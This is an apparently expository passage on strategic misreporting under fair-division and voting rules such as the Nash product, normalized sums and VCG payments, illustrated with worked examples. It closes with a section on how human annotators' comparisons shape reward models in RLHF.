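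Aziz and colleagues also tested these rules on simulated elections with ten projects and between 10 and 100 voters. They generated ballots in three ways. In the first, each voter approved each project with probability 0.3. In the second, voters and projects had random positions in a ball, and voters approved nearby projects. In the third, voters had noisy versions of a common ranking, and each approved the top few projects in their own version. For each setting, they created 1,000 elections, tried every false ballot for every voter, and recorded the largest gain. The table gives the range of results across the three methods with 100 voters.

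| Rule | Elections in which someone could gain | Average of the largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 100% | 11–18% |
| Fair utilitarian | 70–92% | 10–17% |
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 73–74% |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 29–152% |

At least one voter could gain by lying under the Nash product in almost every simulated election, but the largest gain was 64 per cent. Under the maximum payment rule, one voter could multiply their utility by 37. The fair utilitarian rule had slightly lower average gains than the Nash product, so the theoretical worst case is a poor guide to typical gains. But its largest gains were higher, and in one election a voter could multiply their utility by seven.

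These averages describe the best-placed voter in each election, who knows everyone else's ballot and has tried about a thousand alternatives. Chen and colleagues argue that real people lack this information and that finding a good lie may take more effort than the gain is worth. I think this argument is reasonable for a large public budget, but less so for two people who know each other well, like Ann and Ben. The incentive ratio also leaves out the harm to others. When Ann lies about the two goods, she gains 24 per cent and Ben loses 37 per cent. If both lie, their losses depend on where their reports settle, which is a separate question.

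### Why the limit requires divisibility

In a single choice, there is no limit on what a lie can gain under the Nash product. Suppose there are only two options.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 101 | 101 |

B wins if both are honest, and Ann gets 1. If she reports 0.9 instead of 1 for B, its product drops to 90.9, so A wins and she gets 100. Slightly distorting the ratio of her reported values multiplies her utility by a hundred, and replacing 100 and 101 with larger numbers would make the gain as large as we like.

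If Ann and Ben can use a lottery, honest reports lead to almost exactly a coin toss between A and B, which gives Ann an average utility of 50.5. Her best lie is to report zero for B, which raises the probability of A from 50 to 50.5 per cent and her average utility to 51. Lying now gains her about 1 per cent.

The first step of the proof above fails for the single choice because, without lotteries, Ann and Ben cannot move part of the way from B to A. A full move would raise Ann's utility by 9,900 per cent and lower Ben's by 99 per cent. Because her percentage gain is so much larger than his loss, a small step towards A would increase the product, and further steps would increase it until the percentage gains and losses balanced. When they must choose A or B outright, B's product is one point higher, so B is chosen and Ann gets almost nothing.

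Most of the improvement therefore comes from honest people receiving more. The lottery cuts what Ann can get by lying from 100 to 51 and raises what she gets by being honest from 1 to 50.5. A group that wants to discourage lies under the Nash product has good reason to look for a way to divide the outcome, such as taking turns, sharing a budget or drawing lots.

### Efficiency, honesty and a share for everyone

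The Nash product is not strategyproof even when people can divide the outcome, and for shared budgets, any strategyproof rule has to give up another desirable property. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) proves that with at least four projects and six voters, no strategyproof rule can both be Pareto optimal and guarantee every voter that some money goes to a project they approve of. This holds even if voters only mark projects as approved or not.

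Brandt and colleagues illustrate the conflict with five people who each contribute one unit of money. The first approves of projects P and R, the second P and S, the third Q and R, the fourth Q and S, and the fifth only P. Their slides compare three rules.

| Rule | Money for P, Q, R, S | Utilities of the five people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0, 5 |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3 |
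| Nash product | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 |

The utilitarian sum gives everything to the most popular project, which leaves the third and fourth people with nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule spends each person's money on the most popular of their own projects, dividing it equally if projects tie. It is strategyproof and gives everyone a share, but is wasteful. If the money for R and S were split equally between P and Q, the first four people would be just as well off and the fifth would get 3.5 instead of 3.

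Maximizing the Nash product is efficient and gives everyone a share, but the first person can gain by pretending not to like P. The product is then largest when P and R each get 1.67 and Q and S each get 0.83. Because the first person actually likes both P and R, their utility rises from 3 to 3.33.

The proof of the theorem relied on a computer search and runs through 386 sets of ballots. It assumes only a weak form of strategyproofness, which forbids a lie only if it makes the entire budget go to projects the liar approves of. The lie in the 20-voter example does this. Even a rule that prevented only such lies would have to be wasteful or leave somebody with nothing.

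A similar conflict arises when two people divide a single good whose parts differ in value. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) proves that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also ensure that neither person prefers the other's share. This holds whenever each person might have any of three preferences that differ in where they split the good into two equally valuable halves. A rule can have any two of the three properties.

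### Throwing part of the outcome away

For divisible private goods, we can get honest reports by giving up efficiency. *Mechanism design for fair division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2013) proposes the Partial Allocation mechanism, which first finds the division with the largest Nash product, then gives each person only a fraction of their share and discards the rest. The fraction a person keeps is the product of the others' utilities in that division, divided by what that product would be if the person were absent.

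With honest reports, Ann would get good 1 and Ben good 2. Ben's utility is then 80 and would be 100 without Ann, so Ann keeps 80 per cent of good 1, which is worth 48 to her. Ann's utility is 60 and would be 100 without Ben, so Ben keeps 60 per cent of good 2, which is also worth 48 to him.

If Ann reports 21 and 79, the initial division again gives her good 1 and 37 per cent of good 2, worth 74.7 by her true values. But Ben's utility is now only 50.6, so she keeps 50.6 per cent of everything and ends up with 37.8 instead of 48. Her final utility is her true utility for the initial division multiplied by Ben's reported utility for it, divided by 100. This is the Nash product, apart from a constant factor she cannot influence. The initial division maximizes this product if she tells the truth, so she cannot do better by lying.

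Cole and colleagues' truthful mechanism guarantees each person only 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the utility the Nash product would give them, so they may lose up to 63 per cent. This guarantee follows from the limit on how much one person's presence can reduce what the others get. With two people, nobody loses more than half. In our example, Ann loses 20 per cent and Ben 40 per cent. Cole and colleagues also show that no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of their utility under the Nash product.

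We can also waste less if we let people gain a little by lying. Bei and colleagues describe a family of mechanisms between the Nash product and Partial Allocation, indexed by a number c between 0 and 1. The incentive ratio is 2^(1 − c), and everyone gets at least e^(−c) of what the Nash product would give them. At c = 1/2, nobody can gain more than about 41 per cent by lying, and everyone gets at least about 61 per cent of what the Nash product would give them. No deterministic mechanism with that incentive ratio can guarantee everyone more than 71 per cent, so there may be some room for improvement.

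For cake cutting, Partial Allocation is no longer truthful, because people can also lie about which pieces they value. Its incentive ratio is somewhere between 1.445 and 2.718, so it might be easier to exploit than the Nash product. Bei and colleagues restore truthfulness by using randomness, so that lying cannot raise a person's average utility, though it might still help in a particular draw.

Throwing away 20 per cent of one good and 40 per cent of another is hard to justify between two people when a lie could gain one of them at most 50 per cent, because the discarded goods are lost even if nobody would have lied. It makes more sense to discard them if people know a lot about each other and are likely to lie.

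### Lies that require no knowledge of others

A small possible gain is less reassuring if the lie is easy to find. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) studies lies that someone can recognize as attractive without knowing what others will report. Psomas and Verma call a manipulation obvious if it improves either the best or the worst result the liar could get, over all possible reports by the others.

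Suppose Ann and Ben's two goods are indivisible. If Ann honestly reports 60 and 40, she gets good 2, worth 40, when Ben wants good 1 more than she does. If she reports 100 and 0, she vetoes every division that denies her good 1, so she gets it whenever Ben reports any value for good 2. If he also claims to want only good 1, the tie-breaking rule decides. If that rule favours Ann, her worst result is 60 instead of 40.

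Psomas and Verma prove that the Nash product is obviously manipulable in this setting for any number of people. The normalized sum, which gives everyone the same total number of points, is too when there are two people, but can avoid this with three or more. Two rivals with 100 points each can outbid Ann on every item, however she spreads her own 100, so her worst result is to get nothing whether or not she lies, if the rule breaks ties suitably. The normalized sum is less open to obvious lies here because it gives an honest person no protection in the worst case.

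The comparison is more favourable to the Nash product when goods are divisible. Psomas and Verma cite a result that a cake-cutting rule has no obvious manipulation if it asks people for their values, is efficient and gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they think the whole cake is worth. The Nash product meets these conditions. When Ann's two goods are divisible, an honest report gets her at least 50 whatever Ben reports, while reporting 21 and 79 could leave her with as little as 25.

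## Utilitarian sums with limits, and what happens when everyone misreports

A group that wants to keep the utilitarian sum can still discourage uniform inflation, for example by capping the numbers people report, putting everyone on a common scale, or charging people for their effect on others.

### Caps and common scales

Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 100. If Ann multiplies her utilities by ten and Ben is honest, A wins by 102 to 67, just as it would without a cap. If Ben then multiplies his utilities by ten too, the totals become 120, 130 and 110, and B wins again. Both have now reached the cap, so neither can inflate further. But anyone who doesn't know to inflate their reports up to the cap is at a disadvantage.

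A normalized sum scales everyone's reported utilities to the same total. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 points, which the rule divides among options A, B and C in proportion to their reported utilities. Ann's utilities of 10, 6 and 1 become 58.8, 35.3 and 5.9 points, and Ben's 2, 7 and 10 become 10.5, 36.8 and 52.6. The totals are 69.3, 72.1 and 58.5, so B wins. If Ann multiplies her reports by ten, to 100, 60 and 10, she gets exactly the same points.

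Ann can still make A win by distorting the ratios in her report. If she reports 10, 2 and 1, her points become 76.9, 15.4 and 7.7, and the totals become 87.4, 52.2 and 60.3. How far she has to distort her report depends on the scale.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ann gets A if she reports B below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 100 points each | 69.3 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 5.6 |
| Sum, baseline 0 and favourite 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 5 |
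| Sum, least favourite 0 and favourite 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 1 | Impossible |
| Nash product | 20 | 42 | 10 | 2.9 |

Ann's true utility for B is 6, so with 100 points, understating it even slightly is enough to make A win. With the scale in the third row, she cannot make A win. Ben gives C a full point and A nothing, so A can at best tie with C. If a coin toss breaks the tie, Ann gets 5.5 on average, less than the 6 she gets from B.

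But this protection disappears if we add "no agreement" to the list as a fourth option worth zero to both. That option becomes everyone's least favourite, so the third row becomes the same as the second, and Ann can again profit from lying about B.

### Relative utilitarianism

The rule in the third row is known as relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to people who have preferences over lotteries. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who shifts a little probability from Ann's favourite option to her least favourite, and ask how large a shift in the opposite direction for Ben would make up for it. Besides a Pareto principle, they impose three conditions on this exchange rate:

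- It depends only on the preferences of the two people involved.
- It stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- It treats everyone alike.

The exchange rate must then be one to one, so each person's move from their worst option to their best counts equally. Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

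Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, acknowledges that such a rule makes people's utilities comparable by stipulation. His version scales each person's utility so that their baseline is 0 and the best agreement they could get without leaving anyone below their own baseline is 1. He considers people who face a long series of random bargains and are equally likely to be in anyone's position. For a certain class of random bargains, this rule gives them a higher average utility than any other scale-invariant rule, including the Nash product.

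Peitler (2023) makes a different case for relative utilitarianism. A decision-maker who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes, but the Nash product can rank a lottery above them all. For example, it ranks a coin toss between two options above either option when each is nearly worthless to a different one of two people.

### How extra options change the scale

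A drawback of relative utilitarianism is that each person's scale depends on which options are on the list. Dhillon and Mertens accept this, quoting an argument that we can judge how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options, so we must give up Arrow's condition that other options should not matter. The Nash product needs only one further outcome, the baseline.

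Suppose somebody proposes an option E that Ann would adore and Ben would barely accept. The last column uses Pivato's scale.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Product | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.45 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 42 | 0.85 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.025 |
| E | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.01 |

Ann's favourite, E, is now worth 40 to her, so the normalized sum shrinks all her other utilities to a quarter of what they were. C, her least favourite option, wins. She would do better to report only 10 for E, because B would then win again. Under the Nash product, B wins whether or not E is on the list.

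If each person's scale runs from their least favourite option to their favourite, Ann can also benefit from proposing a very bad option. Suppose she adds one worth 0 to her and −10 to Ben. Ben's scale now starts at −10, so his utilities for A, B and C become 0.6, 0.85 and 1, and the differences between them shrink. The totals are 1.6, 1.45 and 1.1, so A wins, although both people rank the new option last. The Nash product and Pivato's version of the sum both exclude the new option because it leaves Ben below his baseline.

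A group can limit such manoeuvres by fixing the list before anyone reports, but someone still has to draw it up. Choosing the baseline can be just as contentious, although the group has to settle only one outcome instead of a whole list.

### Paying for influence

The third remedy, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, puts no limit on the numbers people report. It picks the option with the largest sum of reported utilities, measured in money, and charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others.

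If Ann and Ben are honest, B wins. Without Ann, Ben would get C, which is worth 10 to him instead of 7, so Ann pays 3. Without Ben, Ann would get A, which is worth 10 to her instead of 6, so Ben pays 4. After paying, each has a net gain of 3. If Ann inflates her numbers and gets A, she pays 8, because Ben is left with 2 instead of 10. Her net gain falls to 2.

Honesty is best for Ann whatever Ben reports. Her net gain is her true utility plus Ben's reported utility, minus the most Ben could have had without her. She cannot influence the amount subtracted, so she wants the rule to maximize the sum of the first two terms, which it does if she tells the truth. The Partial Allocation mechanism applies the same idea to the Nash product, but it multiplies instead of adding and discards goods instead of charging money.

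The money has to leave the group. Suppose Ann and Ben instead split their total payment of 7, getting 3.5 each. If Ann reports 5.1 for B rather than 6, B still wins, but Ben appears to make her 4.9 worse off, so he has to pay 4.9. Ann's refund rises to 3.95, so she gains by lying.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies payments to groups that share one language model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model, which assigns a number to every possible response. Training maximizes the sum of the groups' average rewards, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. Each group's rewards are normalized so that they either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1.

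Normalization does not remove the incentive to misreport. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can gain by understating its reward for its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. This holds if the group prefers some responses to others and its reward for even the least favourite is positive. The model then produces that response less often and others more often. With a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, reporting honestly is always best.

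No payments can keep people honest under the Nash product if the stakes can be arbitrarily large. Suppose Ben's report is fixed and Ann's true utilities in dollars are 10, 6 and 1. Honesty gets her B, but a distorted report would get her A, which she values at 4 dollars more. To keep her honest, the rule must charge her at least 4 dollars more for A than for B. If her true utilities are 100, 60 and 10, honesty still gets her B, but the difference in charges must be at least 40 dollars. Multiplying her original utilities by a thousand raises it to 4,000 dollars. No fixed difference is large enough for every scale, and the rule cannot charge her according to her scale, because she would report the cheapest one.

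The same argument applies to a normalized sum that selects B in all these cases. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each group's true rewards are already on the common scale. Payments therefore work with a sum in a meaningful unit, and scale invariance discards the information about that unit.

### Approval voting

Now suppose that everyone may misreport in a single choice, and that every number they report must be between a tiny positive number e and 1. If Ann knows what the others will report, she never needs to report any number other than e or 1.

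She can give 1 to her target option and everything she likes at least as much, and e to everything else, as in the proof that she never needs a false order. Under both the product and the sum, this report cannot lower the target's score or raise the score of an option she likes less, compared with any other report that makes the target win, so she does at least as well.

If everyone reports only e or 1, we can treat a 1 as approval. Suppose k out of n people approve of an option. Its product is e^(n − k), because each person who disapproves multiplies it by e, and its sum is k + (n − k)e. Both increase with k, so both rules select the option with the most approvals. This makes them equivalent to approval voting, in which people may approve of as many options as they like.

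The floor on reports has to be above zero. If people can report zero, each disapproval is a veto under the Nash product because a single zero makes the whole product zero, while the sum still counts approvals.

With approval ballots, Ann and Ben still end up with B. Each approves of their favourite and disapproves of their least favourite, so they only have to decide whether to approve of B. The table gives their average true utilities if the rule breaks ties at random.

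| | Ben approves only C | Ben approves B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Ann approves only A | Ann 5.5, Ben 6 | Ann 5.67, Ben 6.33 |
| Ann approves A and B | Ann 5.67, Ben 6.33 | Ann 6, Ben 7 |

Each is better off approving B, whatever the other does. If both do, B wins with two approvals. Without limits, whoever revised last could always get their favourite under the sum, and usually under the product too. Limits can therefore help the group even though they do not make anyone's report more accurate.

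Ann may want to use intermediate numbers if she is unsure what Ben will report. Suppose they use a capped sum with reports from 0 to 10, and Ben is equally likely to report (2, 7, 10) or (0, 8, 10) for A, B and C. If Ann reports (10, 4, 0), she gets A in the first case and B in the second, which is worth 8 to her on average. If she reports 0 for B instead, she gets A in the first case and a tie between A and C in the second, for an average of 7.75. If she reports 10 for B, she gets B in both cases, which is worth 6.

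In a large election this matters much less. One ballot affects the result only when two options are almost level, and the possible small margins between them are about equally likely. So if raising an option's score a little helps a voter, raising it all the way helps more. Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, find that strategic voters in large elections with several candidates exaggerate in this way, so different voting rules have the same equilibria. In small elections, strategic voters do not necessarily exaggerate.

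*Preference Intensity Representation* states that any two additive rules, which add up the numbers on the ballots, are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. A ballot is extremal if it expresses some preference and is not a mixture of other ballots. Taking the logarithm turns the Nash product into an additive rule, so the Nash product with a positive floor has the same extremal ballots as the capped sum.

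### Lies that settle at market prices

The results are different when people divide goods. If everyone misreports, their reports might settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. John Nash also introduced this idea, but it is separate from the Nash product.

In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considers two people dividing several goods. Each may report any concave, increasing utility function, and also reports how to break ties. Under the Nash product, every "constrained equal-income competitive allocation" for the true utilities is an equilibrium outcome. This is a division that a Fisher market with equal budgets could produce, with the constraint that nobody can plan to buy more of a good than exists. The result also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and others.

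For example, suppose Ann's true values for two goods are 60 and 40, and Ben's are 20 and 80, but both report 50 and 50. Every division that gives each of them half of the reported value has the same product, so the tie-breaking rule can give good 1 to Ann and good 2 to Ben. Their true utilities are then 60 and 80, the same as if both had reported honestly.

Ann cannot gain by changing her report, because the Nash product guarantees each of two people at least half of the total value according to their own report. If one person got less than half, giving them everything would raise their utility by more than 100 per cent, while the other could lose at most 100 per cent. When the product is at its maximum, no reallocation can raise one person's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Ben therefore gets at least 50 of his reported points. Since he reports 50 points for each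 good, Ann's bundle is worth at most 50 points by his report. Good 1 is the best such bundle for her. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

Ben's report acts as a list of prices for Ann, and hers does the same for him. In equilibrium they report the same prices, but these do not have to be 50 and 50.

| Both report | Ann's share of the goods | Ben's share of the goods | True utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
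| 20 and 80 | 100% and 37.5% | 0% and 62.5% | 75 and 50 |
| 50 and 50 | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 60 and 80 |
| 60 and 40 | 83.3% and 0% | 16.7% and 100% | 50 and 83.3 |

In the first row, Ben is honest and Ann copies his values. This is the limit of her earlier lie, in which she reported 21 and 79. Ben has no useful reply, because whatever he reports, Ann gets at least half of the total value as measured by his true values, which leaves him at most 50. In the last row, Ann is honest and Ben copies her. Any prices between these extremes also give an equilibrium, so who does well depends on which prices they settle on.

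The constraint is why there are so many equilibria. At prices of 20 and 80, Ann would like to spend all her money on good 1, which would buy two and a half units, but only one exists. In an ordinary market, the price would rise until she could afford no more than one.

### Conditions and public goods

In 2002, Kıbrıs identified when such reports lead only to competitive allocations. In his model, people own some of every good and keep what they own if bargaining fails. If everyone reports linear utilities, every equilibrium between two people is a constrained competitive allocation for their true utilities. With more people, this result requires an assumption he calls interiority, that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Under interiority the constraint no longer matters, so the equilibria are ordinary competitive allocations.

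Interiority helps because, if two people report different prices, an efficient rule leaves one of them without some good. That person could do better by telling the truth, which guarantees a bundle at least as good as their initial one.

The restriction to straight lines also matters because, as Gómez points out, Sobel found other equilibria with curved reports, in an example Sobel did not regard as pathological. A planner could avoid these equilibria by allowing only straight-line reports, as Kıbrıs suggests.

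Kıbrıs's result holds for any rule that is Pareto optimal and leaves nobody below the baseline, whether or not it multiplies utilities. The utilitarian sum qualifies if we restrict it to agreements that nobody would refuse. Ann can still inflate her numbers under this restricted sum, but Ben can refuse any bundle that, by his report, is worth less to him than what he already owns. This limits her to what she could buy at his prices. The protection requires everyone to know what people own, because, as Kıbrıs notes, people could otherwise lie about that too.

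He also extends the result to a public good that everyone can use. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 coins and can pay for a shared garden. Whatever share of the cost they pay, Ann likes to spend 60 per cent of her money on the garden and Ben 20 per cent. If Ann pays 75 per cent of the cost and Ben 25 per cent, both want a garden that costs 80 coins, with Ann paying 60 and Ben 20. This is called a Lindahl allocation. Each person has their own price, and at these prices everyone wants the same amount of the public good.

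In the corresponding equilibrium, Ann claims that each coin spent on the garden is worth 0.75 coins to her, and Ben claims 0.25. If Ann understates her interest by claiming 0.7, their claims add up to less than the cost and nobody builds the garden. Under the Nash product, the voter who claimed not to value a popular project could rely on others to fund it, but here the garden needs both claims.

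Interiority matters more for public goods. When it holds, all equilibria in straight-line reports are Lindahl allocations. Kıbrıs gives examples where this fails without interiority, even for two people. In one, both people understate how much they value the public good, so they produce none of it, although both would benefit.

### How much the group loses

The price of anarchy measures how much the group can lose when everyone lies. We divide the best possible geometric mean of people's true utilities by the geometric mean in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that lying causes no loss by this measure. In the first row of the table above, the geometric mean is 61.2, and it is 69.3 when both are honest, so the ratio is 1.13.

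*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) shows that when a rule maximizes the product of reported utilities, and utilities are linear, as Ann's and Ben's are, the price of anarchy is at most 2. The proof supposes that one person switches to reporting true values for the goods they would receive if everyone were honest, and zero for the rest. With equal budgets, the resulting price increases add up to at most one person's budget. It follows that the ratio of a person's utility under honesty to their equilibrium utility is at most 2 on average. The geometric mean of these ratios cannot exceed their average, so it is also at most 2.

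They also show that the price of anarchy can reach about 1.445. In their example, most people each want a good that hardly anyone else wants. These people understate its value, get it for very little, and spend the rest of their money on goods they barely care about. About 37 per cent of people depend on those goods, and each of them gets only about 37 per cent of the good they need, while the others gain almost nothing.

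The result is much worse for goods that people need in fixed proportions. Suppose Ann needs only good 1 and Ben needs only good 2, but both claim to need equal amounts of the two. Each gets half of both goods, when each could have had all of the good they need. If Ann alone reports truthfully, she still gets only half of good 1, because Ben claims to need as much of it as of good 2. With n people, the price of anarchy can be as high as n.

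Brânzei and colleagues recommend a different mechanism, Trading Post, in which people divide a budget among the goods instead of reporting utilities. Each person receives a share of each good equal to their share of the money spent on it. If Ann and Ben both put 50 coins on each good, Ann can switch all 100 to good 1 and raise her share of it from a half to two thirds. Ben can do the same with good 2, so the wasteful equilibrium disappears.

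A false report about one good can change how the Nash product spends other people's budgets. Under Trading Post, Ann's bids do not redirect Ben's money, and she can affect a good's price only by spending on it. Trading Post's price of anarchy is at most 2 for all concave utilities, and can be arbitrarily close to 1 for goods needed in fixed proportions. In every equilibrium, both mechanisms guarantee each of n people with equal budgets at least 1/n of the utility they would get from having everything.

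Trading Post does worse in some cases. With Ann and Ben's original values, Ann puts about 54 coins on good 1 and 46 on good 2, while Ben puts 16 and 84. Their utilities are then 60.3 and 56.2, with a geometric mean of 58.2, which is lower than in any of the three equilibria in the table above.

Trading Post sometimes has no equilibrium. If only one person wants a good, they can get all of it with any positive bid, so they keep lowering the bid. Brânzei and colleagues add a small minimum bid in the 2022 version of their paper to fix this. Strategic bidding matters less in large markets. *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* explains that, as the number of people grows, the equilibria approach those of a market where nobody can influence prices.

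### Honest people among liars

The normalized sum can lead to the same divisions as the Nash product. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (1998, published in a journal in 2001) shows that, for any number of people, every constrained equal-income competitive allocation is also an equilibrium outcome of relative utilitarianism. It gives conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes, leaving aside equilibria in which people randomize their reports.

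The normalized sum and the Nash product treat an honest person very differently when only the other person misreports. Suppose Ben honestly reports 20 and 80 for the two goods, and Ann may report any concave utility function. She claims to value the goods in the same proportion as Ben, but says that 99 per cent of the total value would satisfy her completely. If she gets a fraction c of the value, up to 0.99, the normalized sum is c/0.99 + (1 − c). This is largest when c is 0.99, so Ben gets 1 per cent. The Nash product is (c/0.99) × (1 − c), which is largest when c is one half, so Ben gets half.

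Ben can defend himself under the normalized sum by claiming that half of the total value would satisfy him completely. Each percentage point that Ann takes beyond half then lowers his normalized utility by two points. A concave function that runs from 0 to 1 cannot rise that fast beyond the halfway point, so Ann cannot get more than half by reporting one. But Ben has to lie to protect himself, whereas the Nash product guarantees him half of the value if he tells the truth.

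The normalized sum does better if Ann and Ben can only divide 100 points between the two goods, because Ann cannot then outbid Ben on both. If they are honest, she gets good 1 and he gets good 2, and neither can gain by lying unless a tie is broken in their favour. Under the Nash product, Ann could raise her utility from 60 to almost 75 with the same kind of report. The normalized sum's advantage is less secure with more people, because rivals can together outbid an honest person on every good.

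## When the utilities are rewards learned from human comparisons

So far, Ann and Ben have reported their utilities as numbers. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences usually ask people to choose between two answers at a time, and estimate the utilities from these choices. Ann can still exaggerate, but only through the pattern of her choices.

### From comparisons to a policy

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses from a language model to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward function, which scores every response, and then train the model to produce high-scoring responses. The result is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

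The standard method pools everyone's choices and fits one reward function. With unlimited data and no restriction on the function, this ranks responses by the chance that a random annotator prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative. The method doesn't estimate individual utilities, so the Nash product can't be computed from its output. Computing it requires a separate reward function for each person or group, so developers have to record who made each comparison.

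Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) give an early formulation in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They fit a reward function for each party, which may be a person or a group, and average each party's reward over all prompts. They then choose the policy with the largest geometric mean of these averages, and therefore the largest Nash product. Because the data are limited, they judge each policy by the least favourable reward functions that are plausible given the comparisons. Each policy gives one response per prompt, but a party can lose on one prompt and win on another, so with many prompts the outcome is almost divisible, like the brothers' furniture.

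Nash learning from human feedback has a similar name but is a different idea. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game between two policies, each optimized to produce the response people prefer, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium.

### What comparisons reveal

Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response x to response y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

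chance of preferring x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of x − reward of y))).

If the difference is 1, the person chooses x in 73 per cent of comparisons. At a difference of 2.9 this rises to 95 per cent, and at 4.6 to 99 per cent. The scale of Ann's rewards therefore depends on how consistently she answers. If she always chose x, a larger difference would always fit her answers better, so Zhong and colleagues cap the rewards.

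Comparisons do not reveal the zero point, because adding the same number to all of Ann's rewards leaves every difference unchanged. Suppose A, B and C are now three responses to a prompt. Ann prefers A to B 88 per cent of the time and B to C 92 per cent of the time, so her rewards for A and B differ by 2, and those for B and C by 2.5. Ben's rewards are 1, 3.5 and 5, half his earlier utilities. Each row of the table fits Ann's choices equally well.

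| Ann's rewards for A, B, C | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 2.5 | B |
| 2.5, 0.5, −2 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Below Ann's baseline | A |
| 11, 9, 6.5 | 11 | 31.5 | 32.5 | C |

Human comparisons reveal the scale of the learned utilities but not their zero point. Of the two, maximizing the Nash product requires only the zero point, whereas maximizing the utilitarian sum requires only the scale.

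Whether discarding the scale is a loss depends on why some people answer more consistently than others. They may have stronger preferences, or they may read more carefully. The Bradley–Terry model treats both alike, so under the utilitarian sum a hasty annotator has less influence than a careful one with the same preferences. The Nash product removes this difference in influence, but it also ignores real differences in how much people care.

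### Choosing a baseline

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers of learning systems have to specify each party's fallback but usually leave it implicit. Zhong and colleagues, in the original version of their paper, subtract from each party's reward the lowest reward that party gives to any response to the same prompt. The choice of policy then stays the same if we multiply a party's rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them. Zhong and colleagues also mention using a reference policy as the baseline instead.

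The lowest reward is an awkward baseline for a language model, which can produce gibberish or abuse far worse than any serious answer. From that baseline, the gains from all serious answers are nearly equal, and a person's weight depends mostly on how far above the gibberish they place serious answers. Ann could gain influence by understating how much she dislikes the gibberish. Comparisons also measure this distance poorly, because she would almost never prefer the gibberish. She would choose it about once in 1,100 comparisons if the difference in reward is 7, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10.

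With a reference policy, the baseline is the average reward a person gets from the model before this training. This is a natural counterpart to "no agreement" because it is what people would have if the developers changed nothing. Doubling Ann's rewards also doubles her baseline. She can still make her baseline look better than it is by favouring responses typical of the old model.

A later version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues instead adds one constant to everyone's rewards, large enough to make them all positive. They note that the constant doesn't change the predicted comparisons, but that different constants may lead to different policies. Like the offsets discussed earlier, the constant breaks scale invariance, so Ann can gain by answering every comparison more decisively.

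### Firm answers and selective firmness

Now suppose each person's baseline is the reward that their own reward function assigns to a useless answer, W, which both Ann and Ben like least. Ann can be more decisive about every comparison, or only about the one that matters to her.

| | Honest | Firmer on every pair | Firmer on A against B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A over B | 88% | 98% | 98% |
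| Ann chooses B over C | 92% | 99% | 62% |
| Ann chooses C over W | 62% | 73% | 62% |
| Fitted gains for A, B, C | 5, 3, 0.5 | 10, 6, 1 | 5, 1, 0.5 |
| Winner, Nash product | B | B | A |
| Winner, utilitarian sum | B | A | A |

In the middle column, Ann inflates her preferences uniformly, doubling all her gains. A then wins under the utilitarian sum, but the Nash product's choice doesn't change. In the last column, she prefers A to B just as firmly but hesitates between B and C, as if B were hardly better than C. This distorts the ratios between her gains, so A wins under both rules.

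An observer who saw only her choices between A and B could not tell the two strategies apart. Even her full set of answers in the last column fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers rarely maximize rewards alone. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the usual objective subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model. This penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's, which keeps training from changing the model too much. Ann's rewards do not affect the penalty's size, so scale invariance depends on how we combine the rewards and the penalty.

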